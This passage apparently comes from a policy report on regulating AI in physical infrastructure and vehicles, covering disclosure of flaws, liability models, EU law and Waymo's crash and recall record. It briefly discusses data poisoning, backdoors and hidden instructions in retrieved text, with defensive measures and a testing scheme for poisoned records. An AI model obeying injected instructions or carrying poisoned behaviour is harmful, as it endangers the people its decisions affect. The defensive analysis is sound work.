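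Someone who finds a security flaw may prefer to leave it unfixed. In Anderson's example, a US intelligence agency discovers a weakness in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan. The agency has reason to stay silent because it gets credit for its own successful operations and may never hear about foreign attacks on Americans.

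Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and reports can arrive faster than the maker can deal with them. Anderson joked that Microsoft would block emails from a tester who flooded it with bug reports. AI tools that search for flaws could send as many reports to much smaller organisations.

Whoever finds a software flaw gets credit for finding it, but the maintainers, who are sometimes volunteers, have to fix it. Plant operators then have to install the fix, which can mean stopping and retesting a pump.

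Some existing laws deal with parts of this problem. US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan how to handle newly discovered flaws, and United Nations rules require carmakers in many countries to manage cyber risks. Neither helps a volunteer who maintains code that thousands of controllers use.

### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Anderson used a simple model to explain why attackers have the advantage. A large program contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. The defender has 10 million hours and should find about 10,000, but that leaves only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, ten times what his own figures imply. The attacker is ahead either way.)

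The model can also show what happens if AI speeds up both sides equally. The table assumes that each side searches independently for one year.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Those the defender has not found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 |

A speed-up in finding bugs helps the defender only if it is large enough for the defender to find nearly all of them; a moderate one helps the attacker. The defender also needs somebody to fix the bugs, so the balance depends on the speed of repairs as well. If makers repaired just half of the bugs the defender reported, an attacker with a thousandfold speed-up would still have about 500 to choose from. AI can also write repairs, but operators will still have to test them on real equipment.

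Anderson mentions two ways to escape this arithmetic. A single change, such as a new programming tool, may remove a whole class of bugs. Engineers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. In a pump controller, that part might be a fixed pressure limit that the AI model cannot change. The limit would hold whether a dangerous command came from a fault, poisoned data or an intruder.

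Poisoning and prompt injection are harder to repair than ordinary bugs because no single line of code contains the mistake. AI can help by screening outputs or tracing bad data, as in the hospital and code-completion experiments. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act for a user, such as an assistant that reads clinical notes. The suggested precautions include checking where the retrieved text came from and isolating it from the rest of the system. A hospital can take these precautions itself, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

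### If attacks on physical AI are rare

Critics of added security duties can point out that the evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete poisoning attack. Criminals also have easier methods, or no motive to attack the AI at all. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which endangers human drivers too, and a thief gains nothing from confusing a sorting robot. A utility that pays to defend against exotic attacks also has less money for basic measures such as replacing default passwords.

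This is a good reason to put ordinary security first, but it is more persuasive for altered signs than for poisoning. Investigators would probably notice a strange sign at a crash scene. A poisoned model's mistakes can look like ordinary errors, so a lack of known poisoning cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred. Attackers' choices may also change as these systems become more widely used. Few people had reason to attack driverless taxis when there were only a few dozen, and a model that runs hundreds of pumps is a more valuable target than one that runs a single pump.

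Rarity limits how much a duty should cost. Suppose poisoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so a defence that costs $1 million a year would be wasteful even if it worked perfectly. Keeping records of where the training data came from might be worthwhile if it cost $50,000 a year and halved the expected harm by letting the developer find and remove the poison sooner. The developer has to start keeping these records before an attack, because it may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards.

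## Choosing the duty and the party that must carry it

A duty has to fit the reason a firm takes too little care. The firm may be unable to pay for the damage it causes, the harm may be hard to trace, buyers may be unable to judge quality, or one firm's weakness may expose others. For example, a record of where training data came from can help investigators find poisoned data, but it doesn't solve the problem of a supplier that cannot pay for the damage.

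### Firms that cannot pay

The law can require such a firm to buy insurance, so that victims get compensation even if the firm goes bankrupt. If the premium were flat, moral hazard would make the firm even less careful than before, so the insurer has to charge careless firms more. Insurance also works only up to the amount of cover insurers will sell, which Trout puts at about $500 million for most AI developers.

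Prior approval suits harms too large to insure, but it causes delay. Suppose each new pump controller would prevent $3 million of harm a year compared with the one it replaces, but one in ten has a fault that would cause $20 million of harm. The expected harm from the fault is $2 million per controller, and a six-month approval process costs $1.5 million per controller in delayed benefits. If the agency catches half of the faults, it prevents an average of $1 million of harm per controller, which is less than the delay costs. If it catches nine in ten, it prevents $1.8 million, and approval is worthwhile as long as running it costs less than $300,000 per controller.

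### Harm that nobody can trace

A firm can keep logs that show what data a model received, what it did, which version was running and whether staff overrode it. These logs make it easier for victims to prove a case and for engineers to find the fault. Incident reports can also reveal faults that a single firm would miss. If a fault causes one unexplained stoppage per plant every 20 years, a utility with one plant will see too few to recognise a pattern, but an agency that receives reports from 400 plants will see about 20 a year.

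Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, a paper based on research for the European Commission, describe how knowledge of security flaws gets lost. Testers hired to break into a company's systems often find a flaw in another firm's product and recommend telling its maker, but the client declines. A few weeks later they find the same flaw at another company. A duty to report would help, provided the reports reach someone who can use them. The EU's cybersecurity agency collected data on breaches but had no duty to pass it on to affected consumers or safety regulators.

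Firms have reason to report as little as possible, because a report can become evidence against them. A firm that looks hard for failures will report more of them and may seem less safe than a careless rival. Regulators can reduce both problems by punishing concealment more heavily than failure and by checking how thoroughly each firm monitors its products.

Logs also have to be kept long enough to be available when a problem is discovered. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would often take longer than that to detect poisoned data, so the provider could have deleted the logs by then.

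### Quality that buyers cannot see

When buyers cannot tell which products are safe, independent testing can restore the market. The safe controller in the earlier example cost $90,000 to make and was worth $110,000 to a utility, so a convincing test that cost less than $20,000 per controller would let the maker sell it at a profit.

The test is convincing only if the laboratory is strict. Leverett and colleagues warn that a vendor who wants a certificate to help sell a product will look for the most lenient laboratory. Governments tried to solve this for security products by licensing the laboratories, but the process is expensive for whole systems, and each result applies to one product, usually in one configuration. A regulator could itself choose the laboratory and also test products bought on the open market.

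Disclosure is cheaper than testing but depends on the developer's honesty. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a confidential government register of the most advanced models. Developers would disclose their training data sources, their tests and the risks they know of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, which would give developers a reason to register. Because the register would be confidential, regulators could learn about a model's weaknesses without revealing them to attackers, but a utility choosing between two suppliers would learn little from it.

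### One firm's weakness that exposes others

Minimum security standards are the natural remedy when firms share data or software. The two utilities that pooled their maintenance records would each gain $700,000 a year if both defended those records. A rule requiring both to do so would be worth having if inspections cost each utility less than that.

Fixed standards become outdated as attackers change their methods, and detailed ones can make firms spend money on old threats. A standard can instead require a process, such as fixing serious flaws within 30 days. Such a standard stays useful longer, but an inspector may find it harder to tell whether a firm runs the process well.

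### Why approval or testing alone falls short

These remedies can work better together than separately. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that decides how novel to make an AI system. More novelty makes the system more useful but its side effects on the public less certain. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first, which reveals the side effects exactly. The developer can charge users the full value of the system but bears only a small share of the harm.

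Suppose users would pay $1 million for a system, and 1,000 people, including the developer, would share any harm equally. Releasing it is worthwhile overall only if the total harm is less than $1 million. But the developer considers only its own share, a thousandth of the harm, so without regulation it would release the system even if the total harm were $900 million.

Approval blocks systems that do more harm than good, but it gives the developer no further reason to reduce harm from the systems that pass. Suppose the developer can build a cautious version worth $800,000 that does $100,000 of harm, or a novel version worth $1 million that does $900,000 of harm. Both pass because each is worth more than the harm it does. The developer chooses the novel version because it earns more, although the cautious one would leave society $600,000 better off.

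Compulsory testing alone fails because the developer can ignore the result. If a test reveals $2 million of harm but the developer bears only $2,000 of it, the developer releases the system anyway.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would make the right choices without any other rule. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that never pays more than its revenue. Suppose an untested system is worth $1 million, brings in $1 million of revenue, and has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, twice the system's value, so the developer should test it first. But the developer faces only a 10% chance of losing its revenue, an expected cost of $100,000, so it has a strong reason to release the system untested.

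Limited liability works much better after a test. If the test reveals $20 million of harm, the developer withdraws the system, because releasing it would cost the developer all its revenue and it would still suffer its own share of the harm. In the model, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible outcome without requiring a regulator's approval. The remaining drawback is that testing delays systems that were safe enough to release at once. The economists expect this delay to be small because testing usually takes up little of a product's life.

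This is a good argument for combining the two duties, but it depends on a test that reveals all the harm. A small trial cannot reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 plant-years, or a backdoor that an attacker has not yet triggered. The argument also depends on the liability limit. If a licence capped claims at $500,000, the developer would keep half of its $1 million even after a disaster, so it would release a system it knew was dangerous. A regulator that relies on this combination may therefore need to restrict such caps and improve tracing.

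### Should the developer or the operator pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an operator, such as an engineer designing a bridge, who uses AI advice in a decision that could harm others. The operator can pay to check the advice but will not catch every error. The developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but the operator cannot see how much it has spent.

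If the operator has to pay for harm, it checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. The developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer has to pay instead, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may follow bad advice without checking it because the developer will pay for the mistake.

In the paper's numerical example, the AI is either reliable or no better than a coin toss. By its formulas, an operator who is liable for harm checks favourable advice if the chance that the AI is reliable is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range, the operator avoids the risky activity, and above that range, the operator trusts the AI without checking. Making the operator liable gives the better overall result until the technology is about 65% reliable without further investment by the developer. Above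 that level, making the developer liable is better. The right party to hold liable can therefore change as AI improves.

Operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the operator to check the AI. When an AI controller acts in a fraction of a second, nobody can check its decision in time, which is a reason to make the developer liable instead.

Independent testing also affects who should be liable. If testing let everyone see how accurate the AI was, operators would pay more for an accurate system, so operator liability alone would give both parties the right incentives. Another option is to make the developer liable only if the operator checked the AI's advice. That encourages too much checking, and courts would need proof that the check took place.

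The model assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full. A small utility may be the party best placed to check an AI system but still be unable to pay for the damage from a regional outage, so it would need insurance or a financial contribution from the developer.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Regulators also have to decide who must meet a safety standard. Often one firm develops a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as running pumps. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak standard for the specialist alone can reduce safety.

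In the simplest version of the model, a safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share. The developer works on safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. Each firm's cost is the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost. The table shows the model's results when the firms share revenue equally. Safety and profit are in arbitrary units.

| Legal minimum | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
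|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer did less, the product would be less safe and earn less. With a minimum of 0.38, the specialist must reach that level even if the developer contributes nothing. The developer therefore stops its own safety work, because the savings slightly exceed the lost revenue, and the product becomes about a quarter less safe.

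A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer. The harmful range is between them, just below the safety level that the firms would reach by themselves. A regulator that wants an easy first standard could choose a level in that range, so it should first measure what firms already achieve.

A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. Standards for both firms achieve the same safety and leave both better off than they would be with no rule. Without a rule, each firm wants the other to do more but can't trust it to keep a promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

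The result is a warning about how to design rules, not evidence that any existing rule has backfired. It assumes that buyers can tell how safe a product is and will pay for safety, and it leaves out bystanders. Tsoy's later model did not produce the same effect.

### Turning a duty into a test

Article 15 of the AI Act shows that much work remains after lawmakers choose a duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by including backups.

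The article requires, where appropriate, measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the AI itself. These attacks include data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and adversarial inputs, which are "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

None of this gives an inspector a number to check. For a pump controller, a testable version might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

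1. The supplier states where the controller may operate, including the types of pump and sensor and the range of temperatures.
2. The controller must miss fewer than 1% of dangerous pressure rises, with 95% confidence. If it misses none, about 300 independent trials are enough.
3. An outside tester hides 200 altered records in a copy of the training data. The supplier's checks must find at least 190 of them and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the clean records.
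4. Testers with full technical documents spend two weeks feeding the controller false sensor readings. It may stop the pump or raise an alarm, but the pressure must never exceed a fixed limit.
5. The supplier repeats the tests after retraining the model or adding a new type of sensor.

The poisoning test covers only the kinds of altered record that the tester thought of, and a supplier could design its checks to catch only those. The tester should therefore change the method each time. The attack test shows only that one team did not succeed within two weeks.

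The EU expects technical standards to supply this kind of detail. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. But *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing from March, reported delays in publishing the standards and in choosing the national authorities that would enforce the law.

The EU responded by postponing the duties. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the cybersecurity requirements among the postponed rules.

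The compliance deadline for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that machinery will instead get equivalent requirements through its own law, which should apply by the same date.

The law firm Pinsent Masons published a comment that welcomed the delay because the Act cannot work well without clear standards and guidance. If regulators had enforced the word "appropriate" before it was defined, firms would have had to guess what it required. But the delay also means that Article 15 will give suppliers of water-plant controllers no legal reason to defend against data poisoning until almost the end of 2027.

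### What two other EU laws add

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products marketed after 9 December 2026. De Chiara and colleagues note that it now counts software and AI systems as products. It also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work. In 2017, Leverett and colleagues warned that a maker of navigation devices would be liable for a dangerous error, but an online map service with the same function might not be. They expected vendors to move safety-critical functions online to escape liability.

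Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains liable if a hacker exploits a defect in its product, and it can be liable for failing to provide a security update. This gives manufacturers a stronger reason to fix flaws after the sale.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Someone who falls ill because a poisoned model let contaminated water through may have a claim. But if the model shuts down the water supply and a workplace has to close, neither the business nor its workers can use the directive to recover lost income.

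The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets minimum security standards for most products that connect to a device or network. Makers must not sell products with known flaws that attackers can exploit, and they must handle new flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Cars and medical devices are outside the Act because they have their own rules.

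A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, if its maker's formal declaration shows the necessary level of protection. This saves the maker from proving the same thing twice. But a product with a model trained on poisoned data could pass if the assessment covers only ordinary software flaws, so assessors need to test for poisoning specifically.

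### How duties fail

Box-ticking happens when firms satisfy the test without making the product safer. Leverett and colleagues point to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company gamed emissions tests so that its cars would pass. A regulator can look for results that cluster just above the pass mark and for products that do much worse in use than in the test. If controllers miss 1% of dangerous pressure rises in the laboratory and 6% in plants, the regulator should change the test before it demands more paperwork.

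A uniform rule can cost low-risk firms more than it saves. Suppose a safety file costs $200,000 a year and halves the expected harm. If a supplier's model would otherwise be expected to cause $4 million of harm a year, the file prevents $2 million, which justifies the cost. If the expected harm is $50,000, the supplier spends $200,000 to prevent $25,000. A sign of this problem is a group of firms with high compliance costs and few incidents both before and after the rule began.

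The harm a product could do is a better basis for an exemption than the size of the firm that built it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the EU's amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. But a firm with ten employees can supply a model that runs hundreds of pumps.

Any exemption also gives firms a reason to qualify for it. US electricity rules once required security controls at power plants that could start up while the grid was down. The plants' owners could not pass the cost on to customers. Leverett and colleagues describe how some plant managers removed the diesel generators needed for such a start so that the rules would no longer apply. The rules were meant to protect the grid from attack, but they made the grid harder to restart after any failure. A regulator can detect such avoidance by counting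 the firms on each side of a threshold before and after a rule takes effect.

Duties can also protect established firms from competition. A $2 million approval process costs 1% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $200 million, but it could take all of a start-up's money. Large firms can afford to send experts to the committees that write standards. Hadfield criticises the AI Act for relying heavily on private standards bodies, because the industry then helps decide how much risk the public must accept.

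Signs of this problem include fewer new suppliers, prices that rise without a drop in failures, and longer approval times for newcomers than for established firms with similar products. A good safety rule should drive out dangerous suppliers, so a fall in the number of suppliers is not enough evidence by itself. The regulator needs to compare the safety records of the firms that left with those of the firms that stayed.

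Finally, a regulator may lack staff who can judge what firms tell it. In 2017 Leverett and colleagues reported that the typical medical-device regulator in Europe employed no engineers. Government pay was often too low to compete with industry, and some agencies gave technical staff little chance of promotion. A regulator in this position can check whether a safety file is complete but not whether its argument is sound. Its inspectors will report missing documents far more often than technical faults, and outside researchers will find most of the serious flaws.

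The three researchers proposed a shared European agency of safety and security engineers. It would advise each industry's regulators, collect data on failures and flaws, and help make test methods consistent. They preferred this to a single cybersecurity regulator for all industries because most safety rules depend on the details of an industry. They also wanted regulators to test whole systems, since parts that pass their own tests may fail when combined.

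A shared agency could give small regulators access to specialists they could never hire alone. But each regulator still needs at least a few engineers of its own who know when to ask for help.

### Private regulators under licence

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, have proposed another way to obtain expertise. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its technical rules. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

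The US securities industry has a similar arrangement. FINRA, a private body supervised by a government agency, writes and enforces rules for firms that trade securities. But FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield wants private regulators to compete because competition would reward them for inventing better and cheaper ways to test AI. Private regulators could also pay engineers more than most governments do.

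The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, just as vendors look for the easiest laboratory. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator would miss the government's target and lose its licence. That is plausible when failures are frequent. If the target is an accident rate and the regulator's customers have hundreds of accidents a year, the government will soon see whether the regulator is meeting the target.

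Judging private regulators by their results works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the target is no more than one serious failure per 1,000 plant-years, and a private regulator supervises 100 plants. By the rule of three, it would need about 30 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target. A lenient regulator could win most of the market long before then. For such risks the government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods as well as their results, so it would still need its own engineers.

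Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise these regulators. Companies would also need to be able to switch between regulators easily, and each industry would need to be large enough to support several.

### When to end a duty

A duty should end when the problem it addresses is gone, when it costs more than it saves, or when a cheaper duty would achieve the same result. For example, a requirement for prior approval may no longer be worthwhile once insurers sell enough cover and charge careful firms less. Lawmakers can set an expiry date and require a review of the evidence before renewal, although a useful duty may then expire because the legislature is busy or firms have lobbied against it.

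A long period without failures does not prove that a duty is unnecessary, because the duty may have prevented them. A regulator can learn more by relaxing the duty for some firms and comparing the results. Suppose the regulator stops requiring an annual inspection at 200 low-risk plants, and none has a serious failure in five years. That is 1,000 plant-years, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% a year. If a failure costs $10 million, the expected harm without inspections is at most about $30,000 per plant each year.

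An inspection would therefore not be worth keeping at similar plants if it cost $40,000. It might be worth keeping at $5,000, but the trial would be too small to tell. The calculation also assumes that failures at different plants are independent, which is doubtful if the plants all use the same model. It would be an especially poor guide for security duties, because attackers might notice which plants had stopped checking.

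## Applying the test to vehicles

Regulators have more evidence about automated vehicles than about AI in most other physical systems, because road crashes happen often enough to produce useful statistics. A driverless taxi does all the driving within stated limits, and the company that runs it usually owns it. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and brakes a private car while the person behind the wheel has to stay alert. After a crash, a carmaker can often blame that person, whereas the taxi company has no driver to blame.

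### Who pays after a crash

Shavell's four determinants give different answers for the two kinds of system:

| Determinant | Driverless fleet | Driver assistance in private cars |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company records its trips and knows far more than a regulator | The carmaker may hold data that the driver and the victim lack |
| Ability to pay | Ample for Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet; doubtful for a start-up | Usually ample |
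| Chance of suit | High, because the company's name is on the car | Lower, because the driver is the obvious person to sue |
| Administrative cost | Regulators have only a few companies to supervise | Courts must work out what the driver and the system were each doing |

Suppose a software fault causes 20 crashes a year, each doing $1 million of harm, and preventing them would cost $8 million a year. A fleet company that bears 90% of the harm would save $18 million a year by fixing the fault, so it would fix it. Now suppose the same fault is in a driver-assistance system. If juries assign a third of the blame to the carmaker, as the Florida jury did with Tesla, and only one victim in four sues the carmaker, it bears about a twelfth of the harm. Fixing the fault would save it less than $1.7 million a year, so it would leave the fault alone, even though a fix would make the public $12 million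 a year better off. Punitive damages could change this calculation, but a carmaker can avoid most of them by settling.

The driver is also a poor safeguard. IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that rates cars for crash protection, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising an automated system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Only the carmaker can fit a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, or stop the system from working on roads it cannot handle.

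Crash reports alone cannot establish how dangerous these systems are. Most of the reports involve Tesla, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this mainly to the number of Teslas on the road. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven with the system on, which carmakers do not have to report.

A company with a small driverless fleet may also have weak incentives to prevent crashes. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages. Cruise reportedly paid more than that to a single pedestrian. A start-up that could pay only the required $5 million would therefore have less reason than Waymo to prevent its worst crashes.

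### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often filed several reports on one crash, so the records covered only 977 incidents. The researchers excluded incidents on private property, those under manual control and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

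Only Waymo published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for its cars. They compared that rate with police records from the same urban areas and left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers a longer period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third set of figures, from insurance claims.

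| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | More than 270 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer causing serious injury or death |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |

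The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes and has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The results varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers, but in San Francisco the reduction was only 35%. In Austin they crashed 3% more often, though that figure is based on only two crashes. The study found no clear improvement for cyclists, based on three crashes. Waymo's much larger record shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

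The insurance study also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, which often have automatic braking and other aids. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so comparing new vehicles with old ones explains at most part of its advantage.

Teoh and colleagues and Waymo report almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but they count those crashes very differently. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo used 7.47 in its figures to December 2025. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report, which raises the rate by about 47%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Under both methods, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but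 the reduction is 76% in Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% in Waymo's.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in occupied cars. Having no passenger to injure is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean the car drives better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

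Jang also compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which let him include companies that keep their mileage secret. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars also had a smaller share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path. This comparison cannot show whether any company's cars are safe, because the proportions could be the same even if the company's cars crashed much more often than human drivers.

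Both studies depend on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to read them and found that at least 20 of the 112 descriptions of crashes with an airbag deployment never mentioned the airbag. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang thinks the companies' wording caused these errors.

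Beating the average driver is also a modest standard, as Teoh and colleagues point out, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. All three comparisons concern one company, so they are not evidence that Tesla's or Zoox's driverless cars are safe.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Waymo's cars also did dangerous things that happened not to cause a crash, so those failures barely affect the figures above. Federal recall reports show how some of these failures arose.

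The school-bus fault came from a software update, so millions of safe miles with the earlier software could not have revealed it. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

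Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known illegal pass on 22 September 2025, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Austin's school district listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo told it of a fix. NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions, and the company then announced a recall.

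Flooded roads led to a much quicker response. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. The company had strong reasons to act quickly, since a flood could destroy its car and drown its passenger.

Construction zones were a more persistent problem. Six cars drove into closed freeway sections in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, some by driving between the cones. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) mentions no outside test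 of the repair before the cars returned.

The repair failed. Rivers reported that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. The ban and Waymo's own withdrawal elsewhere stopped freeway trips in five metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

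| Fault | Vehicles recalled | What prompted action | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring, citations and a federal investigation | Software update, November 2025; a new federal inquiry is checking whether it worked |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One incident, 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day, with a final repair still to come when Waymo filed its report |
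| Construction zones | 3,871 | Incidents in April and May 2026 | Software update, June 2026; similar incidents followed |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Eleven incidents and California's ban | No freeway driving; no final repair by 30 November 2026 |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | Failures to stay stopped at junctions under police control | Software update before Waymo filed the recall |

Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo announced the last two recalls on 20 November. The vehicle counts are so similar because each recall covered most or all of the fleet. Waymo owns the cars, so it can repair them without persuading thousands of owners to visit a garage.

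In several of these cases the company found the fault and acted before any regulator ordered it to. It did less well at deciding when a repair was good enough. The company loses money every day its fleet stays off the freeway, while road workers bear much of the risk if the fleet returns too soon. Suppose freeway service is worth $2 million a month, all of it to the company, and returning a month early creates a 5% chance of a crash that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $2.5 million, so the company should wait. But if it expects to bear only 60% of the harm, its own expected loss is $1.5 million, so it returns early.

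California's order will stay in force until Waymo shows the state that its corrective action is effective, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the state acted because the incidents had recurred after earlier restrictions and repairs.

Companies have even less incentive to keep their vehicles from blocking emergency crews. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes, the patient may be a mile away and never learn why help was late, so the company loses no customers and faces no lawsuit. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Transportation told developers to fix the problem and called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with emergency crews a danger to the public. Jonathan Morrison, who runs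 NHTSA, said crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off."

### What US law requires

The United States does not require government approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can test cars, investigate defects and require recalls. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, but as of December 2026 none tests how well an automated system drives.

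NHTSA plans to fill this gap with tests of "behavioral competencies," and Morrison hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether its vehicle passes. The agency has already run pilot tests with several companies at junctions, using movable dummies of vehicles and pedestrians to create realistic traffic, according to a Chinese news report on its recent workshop, IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

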